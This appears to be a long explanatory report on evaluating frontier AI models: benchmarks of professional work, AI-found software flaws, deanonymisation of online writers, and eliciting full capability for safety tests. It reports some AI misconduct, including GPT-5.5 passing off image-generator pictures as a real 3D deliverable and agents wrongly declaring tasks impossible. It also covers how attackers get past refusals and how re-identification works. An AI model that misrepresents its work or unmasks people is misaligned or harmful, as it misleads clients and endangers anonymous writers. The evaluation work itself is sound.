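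A model may be good enough to replace a criminal's accomplice long before it is good enough to replace an employee. Without a model, a criminal who can't forge accounts himself needs an accountant, who may refuse, demand a share or go to the police, and the need for such a person stops many crimes. A model only has to do the accountant's tasks, since the criminal doesn't want a helper who can report him. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which refers to a rare weapons specialist, rests on similar reasoning.

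A human accomplice may refuse to help with a crime, and developers train models to refuse too, but a criminal may get around that training. An evaluator should therefore measure how well the model does the accomplice's tasks with its safeguards off, and separately measure how often the version customers use refuses them.

Human reviewers are also a barrier. For example, one maintainer refused harmful code from one of the AI Security Institute's agents. But the software company that He and colleagues studied let software take over many of its reviews. Before a company hands a reviewer's tasks to a model, someone should find out what the reviewer has been stopping. To test a model in the clerk's role, an evaluator could hide ten false invoices among a thousand real ones and count how often the model stops and tells someone.

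Few benchmarks of professional tasks include a safety component. *ShellBench* (2026) compares seven sets of such tasks and finds one in only AutomationBench. Its 600 business workflows contain company rules that the agent has to follow, as well as misleading records.

### From tasks to a head count

To find out how much of a role a model can fill, an evaluator lists the role's tasks and the share of working time each one takes. She tests the model on each task and compares its results with work that a client or employer accepted from a professional. Then she measures how long people spend checking the model's results and fixing the bad ones, and works out who is still needed.

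Suppose a task takes a professional seven hours. The model does it in minutes, but a person needs an hour to check each result, and only half the results are acceptable. The person does the other half again from the beginning. On average, each task then takes

human hours = checking time + (1 − acceptance rate) × repair time = 1 + 0.5 × 7 = 4.5

The saving is 36%. It depends heavily on the checking and the repairs, as the other rows of the table show.

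| Acceptance rate | Checking | Repair of a rejected result | Human hours per task | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour | 7 hours | 4.5 | 36% |
| 50% | 3 hours | 7 hours | 6.5 | 7% |
| 50% | 1 hour | 3 hours | 2.5 | 64% |
| 90% | 1 hour | 7 hours | 1.7 | 76% |
| 14% | 1 hour | 7 hours | 7.0 | None |

Twenty people who did nothing else would complete 100 of these tasks in a 35-hour week. If people accept half of the model's results, the same 100 tasks take 450 hours, or 13 people. The role remains because these 13 people redo the other half, so all of them must still be able to do the whole task.

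If the task fills only 40% of the week, the saving falls to 14% of the week, or about three people out of twenty. A firm that does only this task keeps all twenty if lower prices bring in 56% more orders.

The calculation assumes that the checker catches every bad result, but a checker who has stopped doing the work herself may become worse at judging it. The acceptance rate would then rise because she was missing errors. Mondal and Bhardwaj want evaluators to test people again without AI after they have used it for some time, because help with a task can leave a person's own skill no better or even worse.

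### Comparing models with professionals

The tasks in three public benchmarks come from professionals' own work. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a team at OpenAI based the tasks on the work of people in 44 occupations, who had an average of 14 years' experience. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. CoinGeek reports that experts rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the launch in September 2025, as good as or better than the professional's on 47% of 220 tasks.

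That doesn't show that clients would accept the model's work, even though it sounds close to parity. An expert may prefer the model's report to the human's and still think a client would send both back.

The later GDPval scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis are *Elo ratings*, which rank models but don't show how often they beat professionals. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports a rating of 1861 for Claude Opus 5, over 100 points ahead of Claude Fable 5. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. Artificial Analysis (2026) also found that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 60 for Opus 5. An employer could learn from these figures which model to try first and something about its running cost, but not how many of its results she could use.

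*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring that. It collected 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers, including product designs, floor plans and animated videos. Each came with the brief, the input files and the professional's result. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours. Three people compare the model's version with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the model's.

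The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. It would have earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991 (1.2%), so its successes were mostly on cheaper projects. The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is expected when evaluators reject nearly every project. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the models' work becomes more complex.

By mid-2026 the best score had risen to 15.8%, which Claude Fable 5 achieved, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the rise probably came from a better harness. The newer models had up to 24 hours and usually $50 per project ($150 for Fable 5), and a second agent criticised the first one's work until it approved the work or the budget ran out.

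If checking took an hour, a client who gave Fable 5 every project of median length would save about 7% of the human time. She would lose time on projects that take a person less than about six hours. She would do better to give it only the kinds of work it is good at, but she couldn't choose them by length, because the Center for AI Safety found that success on these projects did not fall when they took people longer. Current models can't transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. METR's time horizons are based on the assumption that longer tasks are harder, so they are a poor guide to a role that mixes such different work.

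The client also could not safely leave the checking to another model. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.3% and 8.3%, respectively. One project required GPT-5.5 to produce a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it. The 3D model was crude, and GPT-5.5 had made the attractive picture with an image generator. A checker had to open the 3D file to notice.

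*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,490 tasks from 55 fields of computer-based work. More than 250 experts helped to build it, contributing projects they had already completed. Scripts do most of the grading, typically by comparing the agent's result with a hidden reference. Many tasks have a condition that the result must meet before anything else counts. For example, if the agent's instructions for a cutting machine would make the tool collide with something, the agent scores zero, however accurate the shape is.

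The best agent in the original paper fully passed 24.0% of the tasks, and most agents passed none in the hardest group. On a later set of 122 tasks, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first with 45.9%. GPT-6 Astra is fourth with 42.6%, four tasks behind, a gap too small to show which is better. The tasks changed between the two versions, so the rise from 24.0% to 45.9% reflects both progress and a different test.

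Gemini 4 Carbon averaged 77.4% with partial credit, but it could save an employer less than three-quarters of the work. If its only mistake in a spreadsheet is one wrong figure, a person may still have to check every figure to find it.

The benchmark grades answers with a script, so it can include only tasks with a definite right answer. Sun and colleagues reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" but accept a task to reproduce an existing game, because a program can compare the copy with the original. Game designers use their judgement mostly on open-ended tasks like the first. Only two of the current 122 tasks are legal work, so the benchmark also provides almost no evidence about whether a model could do a lawyer's job.

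All three benchmarks leave out much of the work that surrounds a finished piece. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, such as tutoring and project management. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed it with GDPval and a third benchmark in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect progress on these tests to correlate with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained to show that a model could automate a whole profession. The App Store experiment included some of the surrounding work, but it was a single run.

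### Do economic benchmarks measure anything of their own?

A developer who lists a GDPval score beside a mathematics score implies that the two measure different things. In August, Zhu (2026) tested this in *One Capability or Many?* with scores from a public leaderboard. The scores covered 96 model versions, each tested on the same 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work.

One test used *factor analysis*, a method for finding a few hidden variables that could explain why scores rise and fall together. If children aged six to sixteen took tests in spelling, arithmetic and swimming, their scores would rise together because older children do better at all three. To find out whether swimming is a separate ability, a researcher would first have to adjust for age. Zhu adjusted for release date in the same way, since newer models do better at nearly everything. Under the rule he had fixed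 in advance, only one factor remained, and all 12 benchmarks shared it. By this test, the economic benchmarks don't measure a separate ability.

In his other test, he hid the scores on one benchmark at a time and predicted them from the other 11, first with a single average and then with three factors. For the economic benchmarks, the average explained 77% of the differences between models and the three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small, but its 95% interval excluded zero, so by this test a single measure of general capability leaves out information that helps predict these scores.

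The tests disagree partly because they use different thresholds. A second factor counts only if it explains more than random data of the same size would. With 96 models that threshold is high, at 1.57, and the second factor's measured strength was 0.91. The prediction test requires only that predictions improve slightly but reliably.

The result shows that models differ in more ways than a single average can capture, though this depends on the method. When Zhu used decision trees, the three factors' advantage reversed, although the trees predicted the economic scores less well overall. The three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks by at least as much, on average, as for the economic ones, so the result doesn't show that paid work needs a separate ability.

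For a buyer, a high rank on GDPval is therefore mostly a sign that a model is recent and generally strong. Zhu recommends comparing models released at about the same time. But an employer can't use his analysis to judge whether any of them is good enough, because it uses only the differences between models. If every model's score on a benchmark rose by the same amount, his findings wouldn't change, though much more of the models' work might be acceptable. He did not include the Remote Labor Index or Agents' Last Exam, and neither of his tests compares scores with workplace outcomes.

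### Interns and leaders

Some developers describe their models' abilities with the names of human roles. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defined the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities.

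The definition covers an intern's tasks, but a human intern can also ask why an experiment is worth doing or tell her supervisor that a result looks wrong.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people still had to intervene in over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. An intervention might be a one-word approval or an hour of debugging, and the figure excludes failed tasks. If agents succeeded on 60% of all such tasks, they would have succeeded without help on fewer than 30%. To make "intern" a measurable claim about capability, OpenAI would have to specify the tasks, the hours of supervision and the share of results that researchers used, and compare these with a real intern's.

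Later that month, Anthropic reported in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" corresponds to Anthropic's level AL4, at which people still supervise the work. Readers could easily take the word to mean more, because a person who leads a research project usually chooses its direction and answers for the outcome. The 26% share of the work also doesn't mean that Claude could replace 26% of the staff.

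Anthropic acknowledges using its own models to make the ratings. The Center for AI Safety's experience is a reason for caution, although its judge had a different task. That judge was accurate on average for the older models but rated the newer ones far too highly. A similar error here would exaggerate both the ratings and their rise. Anthropic could check for this by having people outside the company rate a random sample of the same work from February and August.

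In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and had independent researchers judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

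The study shows that a model can do all the engineering in a research project without producing research that an expert accepts. An evaluator who counted only the engineering tasks would have concluded that the model could fill the researcher's role. Two cases can't establish a success rate, since a model that produced acceptable results half the time would fail both times in a quarter of such trials. The original authors may also have preferred their own approach, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. The study doesn't refute either company's claim, because both describe work that people direct or supervise.

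### What employment data can confirm

Employment figures come too late to guide a release, but they can test earlier forecasts. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 freelancers on the platform Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. In the kinds of work most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7% after ChatGPT came out. Freelancers' profiles, education, job history and ratings became less useful for predicting who got hired, and their hourly rates became more useful.

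The best published score on the Remote Labor Index before mid-2026 was only 4.2%, so agents that complete whole projects probably explain little of this fall. A more likely explanation is that clients used chatbots to do some of the work themselves. A client who writes her own product descriptions with ChatGPT doesn't need an agent that can satisfy a panel of judges. (The two studies cover different mixes of work, so the comparison is rough.)

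In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of freelance work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Both companies have a commercial interest in that conclusion. Demand on one platform can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI. And freelancers sell finished work to clients who usually keep responsibility for how it is used, so their experience may not apply to an accounts clerk or a safety inspector.

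Even perfect employment figures would not answer the main question. In the earlier example, the model cuts the time each task takes by 36%, but the firm might employ 13 people or 20, depending on its orders. A better way to check such a forecast after release would be to ask firms how many human hours they spend on each accepted result, including time spent checking.

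## Finding which hidden facts the model can reveal

Private investigators can often work out who runs an anonymous account, but they charge so much that most people who write under a false name don't have to worry about being investigated. A model that can do the same work for a few dollars would put those people at risk of being identified.

A *hidden fact* is something true of the world that stays unknown because finding it takes too much skill or labour. Examples include an anonymous writer's name, a flaw in a widely used program, and the place where someone took a photograph. A hidden fact can also be a conclusion that someone can draw only by reading several public documents together. For example, a company's plan for a new factory may be apparent from its job adverts, land purchases and planning applications.

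Someone can learn such a fact by combining details from public posts, without breaking into a system. Suppose a nurse in a city of a million people complains about her hospital under a false name. Over two years she mentions her job, a marathon she ran and the country where she grew up. If one resident in 100 is a nurse, one in 200 has run a marathon and one in 50 grew up in that country, and these traits are unrelated, only about one person in the city has all three. Together the posts could identify her, even though each was harmless by itself.

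### How to measure a search

An evaluator first identifies the hidden fact and the people who rely on it staying hidden, since the same ability can expose a swindler or a dissident. She then tests the model on cases whose answers she knows and measures two rates. The *hit rate* is the share of findable facts that the model finds. The *false-match rate* is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts, such as people it wrongly names as the author of an anonymous text.

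The evaluator needs as many candidates as a real searcher would face, because picking one person out of 100 is much easier than out of a million. She also needs cases where no candidate is correct, to see whether the model names somebody anyway.

Then she compares the model with a specialist or an older tool working on the same material. If a specialist finds the same fact for $5,000 and the model finds it for $5, the model adds little against a single rich target. But it lets someone look for such facts about a thousand people, none of whom would have been worth spending $5,000 on.

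The model may also have read the answers in training. To test whether it can work out the company's plan for a factory, she would choose a plan announced after the model's training ended and give the model only earlier documents.

### The flaws that Claude models found

Undiscovered software flaws avoid this problem because the model can't have read about them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how a team at Anthropic searched for such flaws. The team put a program and its source code in an environment without internet access and gave the model a short instruction to find a security flaw. Many copies of the model worked at once, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. A final copy checked each report and discarded reports of trivial flaws.

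The oldest flaw was 27 years old and affected OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so a specialist's fee should be compared with the cost of the whole search. Searching OpenBSD took a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Nobody paid specialists the same amount to search the same code, though human reviewers had missed this flaw for decades.

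Anthropic also claimed to have found thousands of other severe flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the company had extrapolated this figure from 198 reports that experts had checked by hand. The experts gave 89% of those reports the same severity rating as the model. The objection was reasonable because Anthropic sent the experts the findings that looked most severe, which may not be typical of the rest.

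There is much more evidence now. Anthropic publishes a running count for all its Claude models, including Mythos Preview.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models reported | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 629 |

Thousands of the flaws are therefore real, although other people had already reported some of the confirmed ones, and maintainers are unlikely to repair some. The 94% confirmation rate may not hold for the candidates that no outside firm has reviewed, since Anthropic prioritizes severe findings. It sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside check.

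Maintainers had repaired about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic and the maintainers now know about the rest, and so would anyone who stole the list.

### Could smaller models have found them?

Stanislav Fort's company, AISLE, runs a competing system for finding flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort showed eight smaller or cheaper models one of Anthropic's featured examples, a faulty function from the FreeBSD operating system. All eight found the flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens. They did much worse on the 27-year-old flaw, which only one model fully explained.

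A reader then noticed that one of the small models also reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort gave the repaired code to six models, three times each, and they raised a false alarm in 12 of the 18 runs. False alarms matter in a real search because they can far outnumber the real flaws. If a program has 10,000 functions and ten are flawed, a model that catches all ten but wrongly flags 5% of the others will produce about 510 reports, about 500 of them false.

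Semgrep, another security company, reports a less favourable result in *Needles and haystacks*. It tested several models, and none found the flaw correctly when given the whole file or reliably when given only the relevant function. Both Semgrep and the essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* attribute AISLE's success to the detailed hints in its prompts.

Fort's experiment shows that some small models can recognise a featured flaw once someone has isolated the right code and explained its setting. As Fort acknowledges, it doesn't show that they could have found that code among hundreds of thousands of files or turned the flaw into a working attack. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview turned flaws in an old version of Firefox into working attacks 181 times, while Claude Opus 4.6 had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. The AI Security Institute, which doesn't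 sell a security product, counted Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen.

AISLE has since tried to show that small models can do the searching too. *System Over Model* describes a simple program that used small models to scan code without being told where to look, and found the FreeBSD flaw. AISLE already knew about that flaw, so the new flaws that FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed are better evidence. To compare the models fairly, someone would have to give each the same unexamined code, harness and budget, then count confirmed flaws and false alarms. The result would affect the decision to release a model, because withholding it protects little if cheap public models can find the same flaws.

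### From a writer's traits to a name

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) found that language models could infer personal traits that a writer had not stated, such as where she lives and how much she earns, from ordinary text. Anonymising the text did not effectively prevent this. Such traits narrow the search for a writer even when they don't identify her by name.

To test whether a model can take the last step, researchers need to know the right name without exposing anyone. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers from the profiles, and an AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person from a description. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly,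 and mostly gave no answer for the others. Its *recall*, or hit rate, was 67%, and its *precision*, the share of its answers that were right, was 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, and the researchers think the same work could take a human investigator hours.

In a larger test, Lermen and colleagues tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts in a pool of about 89,000 from Hacker News. A model summarised what each person had revealed, a search picked out the 100 accounts most similar to each profile, and other models chose one and rated their confidence in the match. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of the answers were right, the system identified 45.1% of the people. An older method, adapted from an attack on anonymised Netflix ratings, identified 0.1%.

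This comparison puts the older method at a disadvantage, because it was designed for tables of film ratings. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) returned to the Netflix data, using pools of 1,000 users, and found that a strong agent with plain-language instructions could reproduce the original attack. The main advantage of the newer models may therefore be that nobody has to design a method for each kind of data.

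People who link to their LinkedIn pages are probably easier to identify than people who want to stay anonymous. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) provides some evidence of how much this matters. Wen and Li used a language model to write 822 artificial interviews from facts about real people who had identified themselves on Reddit, and the best models named 47% to 48% of those people. Among 1,250 real anonymised interviews, Wen and Li could verify matches for only 43, or 3.4%. The gap is hard to interpret, since a smaller model did much of the work on the real interviews and nobody could confirm the names, but it is a good reason not to apply the 48% to anonymous writers in general.

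Wen and Li also tested defences on 143 interviews that at least one model had solved. A standard program that masks names and places reduced Kimi K3's success rate only from 97.2% to 85.3%, because most of the clues were in ordinary phrases about the person's work. An instruction to protect privacy reduced the average success rate across all models from 75.1% to 21.6%. Under that instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never gave a correct name, but its searches had found the right name for 62% of the interviews. An evaluator who read only the final answers would have concluded that the model couldn't identify anyone.

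Three models also named 15% to 28% of the people in the full set without web search, so cutting off search would not remove the ability.

### Why most matches can be wrong

Suppose a model has a hit rate of 70% and a false-match rate of 1 in 100,000, and someone uses it to search a million people for the author of a post. On average it will find 0.7 true matches and about 10 false ones, so only about 6.5% of its matches (0.7 / 10.7) will be right.

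A second clue can remove most of the false matches. Suppose the author mentions playing the bassoon, and a check for bassoon players keeps 90% of true authors but only 1% of other people. The 10 false matches fall to 0.1 and the 0.7 true ones fall to 0.63, so about 86% of the remaining matches are right. But the second clue has to be unrelated to the first. If the model had picked people who write about orchestras, half of the false matches might play the bassoon too.

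| Search | True matches | False matches | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million people, first clue | 0.7 | 10 | 6.5% |
| With an unrelated second clue | 0.63 | 0.1 | 86% |
| With a related second clue | 0.63 | 5 | 11% |
| 1,000 employees, first clue only | 0.7 | 0.01 | 99% |

The last row applies to the nurse if her hospital has 1,000 staff and knows that one of them wrote the posts. Her employer could then get the right name from the same model that would give a stranger mostly wrong names.

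A recent test on Google's search records produced results much like those in the first row. European law requires Google's owner, Alphabet, to share anonymised search records with competitors. In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) tried to find named people in a sample of these records. A team of six spent three weeks profiling 98,501 people, mostly from the programmes of conferences and other public events, and using Google's Gemini model to look for matching searches.

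The team proposed 1,972 matches. Google confirmed 93, rejected 1,118 and could not settle the other 761. Between 4.7% and 7.7% of the matches were therefore right, depending on whether one counts the unsettled ones as wrong or leaves them out. Each confirmed match took about three hours of work, or €105 in wages. An intruder would not have had Google to check the names, and would have been left with a mostly wrong list. Alphabet paid for the study but did not choose the methods of attack.

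Confidence ratings can help an intruder to shorten such a list. In Wen and Li's tests, the six strongest models were right in 89% to 97% of the answers that they marked as high-confidence. However, every one of those interviews had a right answer to find. To see what happens when many searches have none, Lermen and colleagues use the formula

precision = m × h / (m × h + m × w + (1 − m) × f)

where m is the share of searches that have a right answer, h is the hit rate, w is the share of those searches in which the system picks the wrong person, and f is how often it names somebody when there is no right answer.

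The researchers report that their system could still find about 9% of findable people at 90% precision when only one search in 10,000 had a right answer. For that, the system can return a false match in at most about one in a million searches that have no right answer. They ran only about 5,000 such searches, so they must have seen no false matches at that setting. But zero in 5,000 is also compatible with a true rate of about 6 in 10,000, and at that rate only about 1.5% of the matches would be right. They would need about three million such searches without a false match to support the 90% figure.

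*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) accepts far more false matches, with a false-acceptance rate of 10%. It tested whether an AI company could recognise customers who send their prompts through an anonymising service. At that rate, an attacker could link at least one conversation to its author for 50% to 75% of users in a collection of programming sessions, and for about 10% in a collection of general chats. If the false-acceptance rate applies to each person checked, a search of a million people would produce about 100,000 false matches, while a search among five suspects would often produce none.

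### Where someone took a photograph

Phones can store a location with each photograph, and such data once revealed where the software entrepreneur John McAfee was. A person can delete that data before posting a picture, but a model may still be able to work out the location from road signs, plants or the style of the houses in the picture.

*GEO-Detective* (2025) describes an agent that infers locations in several steps, using tools. The agent was more accurate than existing methods in difficult cases and cut the share of "unknown" answers by more than half. Fewer unknowns are an improvement only if the new answers are right, so an evaluator should report how far each answer is from the true location and how often the model is confidently wrong.

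How close the model's guess of a photograph's location must be to count as a hit depends on the threat. Someone who has fled a violent partner may be in danger if he learns which town she lives in, while a burglar needs to know which house. An evaluator could take new photographs herself, so that the model can't have seen them, and give the same ones to people skilled at locating pictures for comparison. She should also test several photographs by the same person, since a second picture gives the model another clue.

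### Concealed nuclear forces

Nuclear states hide some missiles on submarines and trucks so that an enemy can't destroy them all in a surprise attack. Some analysts fear that AI could find these missiles by combining satellite images, radar and other sensor data faster than people can. A state that thought it could find all of its rival's missiles might be tempted to strike first, and the rival might launch early for fear of losing them.

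One reply is that the attacker has to find nearly all the launchers at the same time. If a country has 20 launchers and the attacker has a 90% chance of locating each one, the chance of locating all 20 is about 12%, and the attacker misses two on average. The owner can also move the launchers, build decoys and use AI to improve the hiding places. A model also can't find a submarine that no sensor has detected.

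The 12% figure is based on the assumption that finding one launcher doesn't help find the others. If all the crews follow the same routine, a model that learns the routine may find every launcher at once. The fear that launchers will be found could also be dangerous even if the search would fail, because governments have to act on what they believe a rival can do.

A developer can't test this ability directly, since the true locations are secret. It could instead test whether a model can find ordinary lorries in satellite images, and check the answers against their owners' location records. Releasing a general-purpose model probably helps less here than in the search for an anonymous writer, because a state would also need satellites and sensors, which few states have.

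### Few thresholds for hidden facts

The company thresholds described earlier cover only one kind of hidden fact, software flaws. None covers identifying an anonymous writer or working out where a photograph was taken. Neither is among the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice says developers must always assess, although the Code also requires developers to look for risks to fundamental rights, which could cover both.

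OpenAI's five criteria suggest why. Unmasking people has a plausible path to harm, researchers can measure it, the low cost is new, and nobody can make an exposed name secret again. But exposing one person falls far short of what OpenAI counts as severe harm. A government that unmasked all its critics at once might cause harm that severe, so whether unmasking meets the severity criterion depends on the number of searches the developer considers.

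Wen and Li want developers to test for re-identification before release. d'Entremont and colleagues show how a developer could set a limit in advance. They used existing privacy standards to decide that one team should be able to identify no more than 0.47% of its targets. Their team identified 0.094%, but the rate would have exceeded the limit, at 0.867%, if all the unclear matches had been right. In one Belgian district, it was 0.671% even without the unclear matches. A developer who set a similar limit for a model would have to check it separately for the people whom identification would harm most, because a rate that is tolerable for conference speakers could get police informants killed.

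## Choosing tests and running the model at full strength

The team that searched for named people in Google's records found a number within its limit, but a better method or more time might have found more. If the number had been over the limit, extra effort could only have raised it further.

In any test, one success shows that a model can do something, provided it didn't cheat, guess or remember the answer, but a failure shows that the model lacks the ability only if the attempt was good enough. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers, sets two conditions for concluding that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The model must fail at a task that any model with the ability could do, and it must keep failing after a serious effort to make it succeed, as strong as that of a criminal who had the model's files and could retrain it.

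### From a quick comparison to a full simulation

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three types of assessment, which differ in cost and in how much they can prove. In the earlier example, a person with two years in IT support wants to copy a file from a company's finance server.

A *relative capability assessment* compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of an earlier model. If the new model does worse at cyber tasks than one the developer has already judged safe without safeguards, the developer can stop testing. It can also stop if the two models score about the same and the new one will have the same safeguards as the earlier one. These tests are mostly automatic and take days.

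Comparing the new model's benchmark scores with an earlier model's is not enough when the new model scores higher and may be close to a threshold, because a small rise in score could then mean a large change in risk. It is also not enough when the new model can do something the old benchmarks don't cover, such as giving advice from live video of a laboratory bench. An unexpectedly low score is another reason to investigate, since something may be wrong with the test. The comparison should be with the last model that had a fuller test, because small increases over several releases add up.

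A *bottleneck assessment* tests the model only on the step where people usually fail. Suppose security experts say that people in IT support usually fail to get from an employee's computer to the server. If the model can't help with that step, the evaluator can conclude that the risk is low. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the assessment takes between a few days and a couple of weeks for a model near a threshold. The conclusion is wrong if the experts chose the wrong step, or if a criminal can use a second model for the step that the first one fails.

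If the model gets past every bottleneck the experts can name, the developer can add safeguards or go on to a *threat simulation assessment*, which covers most of the scenario from start to finish. The evaluator might give 20 people the model and 20 people ordinary tools, and count how many in each group get the file. She then doesn't have to assume that one particular step is decisive. But a simulation can still miss a real effect, as Hong's laboratory trial may have done. Because simulations are so expensive, the Forum suggests running them occasionally to measure the risk from AI in general, and using cheaper comparisons to apply the results to particular models.

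A more expensive test is worth paying for only if its result could change a decision. A developer may instead put in safeguards strong enough for any plausible result, release the model to a few users and continue testing.

### Bringing out the model's best

In any of these assessments, the testers stand in for potential attackers. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains that the testers' failure shows a limit on what an attacker could do only if they are at least as capable as the attacker. A hundred full-time contractors are probably more capable than the likely pool of lone terrorists, but no team can stand in for everyone who will work on a downloadable model in the years after its release.

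Developers don't always specify which attackers they are trying to match. Stelling and colleagues gave one framework 75% on this criterion because it tied the testers' effort to the resources of likely attackers. The framework lost marks partly because it didn't state what those resources were.

The evaluator first needs a version of the model that seldom refuses. Some developers keep one for testing, since even attackers with few resources can often get around the public version's refusals. The evaluator then gives the model tools and a harness. Guidelines from METR (2024) require that the model at least be able to reason step by step, use a command line and see its output, and manage tasks involving more text than it can handle at once.

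An evaluator should try several harnesses and use the best, but the best score is partly luck. If ten equally good harnesses each have a true success rate of 50%, the highest score on a set of 20 tasks will be about 67% on average. METR therefore has evaluators improve the harness on one set of tasks and measure the model on another.

Next she reads the record of every failed run. METR sorts failures into three kinds:

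| Kind of failure | Example | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The harness cuts off the end of the instructions | Fixes it and runs the task again, or counts the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Tries to fix it on the practice tasks, but lets it stand in the final test |
| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Treats it as spurious, or fixes it on the practice tasks only |

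How the evaluator counts failures caused by the harness can change the result considerably. Suppose a model succeeds in 4 of 20 runs, and a harness fault caused 6 of the 16 failures. Its success rate is 20% if those six runs count as failures and 50% if they count as successes. If the evaluator repairs the fault and two of the six then succeed, the rate is 30%. METR's *autonomy evals guide* warns that evaluators can overstate the model's ability by forgiving a real failure or understate it by missing an easy repair. METR also treats a large drop in the score after testers exclude or repeat runs as a sign of manipulation.

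An agent's report that a task can't be done is weak evidence that the model can't do it. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) found that in most of the long runs it examined, agents repeatedly tried to stop early or judged their task impossible. With another of the study's methods, the same model kept making progress late in its runs.

Finally, the evaluator leaves a margin for improvements after release. A margin of a few points may be too small, since changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games. METR's template also requires new tests after a fourfold increase in effective training compute, and at least every six months. In its 2024 guidelines, METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and suggests that a second team try to improve it.

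METR described those guidelines as informed guesses because it had not yet carried out a full evaluation with them. They also require more access than an outside evaluator may have. Someone who can use only the public version of a model can't remove its refusals or retrain it. Ziosi and colleagues found no agreement on how much access developers should give.

### How much the budget matters

A model needs time as well as tools. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models between 10 and 1,000 times the usual number of tokens on five benchmarks. Each model tried every task five times with feedback on whether its answers were right and five times without, and could submit answers repeatedly in both cases. The researchers also used earlier results from two sets of cyber tests.

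Larger budgets helped in mathematics, cybersecurity, general expert knowledge and command-line work, and newer models usually scored higher with them. Allowing models to resubmit helped on every benchmark. Feedback helped most on expert questions and software repairs. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods, so a determined user might do better.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) measures the effect by how long the tasks take a person. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the leading models had an 80% chance of completing cyber tasks that take a person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Long tasks are the first to run out of budget, so tests with a small budget can't show the abilities that a frontier model is most likely to have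 gained.

More tokens don't always help. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. The AI Security Institute (AISI) expects the largest gains on tasks where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that scores eventually levelled off for models from every period it examined. Evaluators can therefore raise the budget until the score stops rising. If they have to stop earlier, as AISI did on its cyber ranges, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

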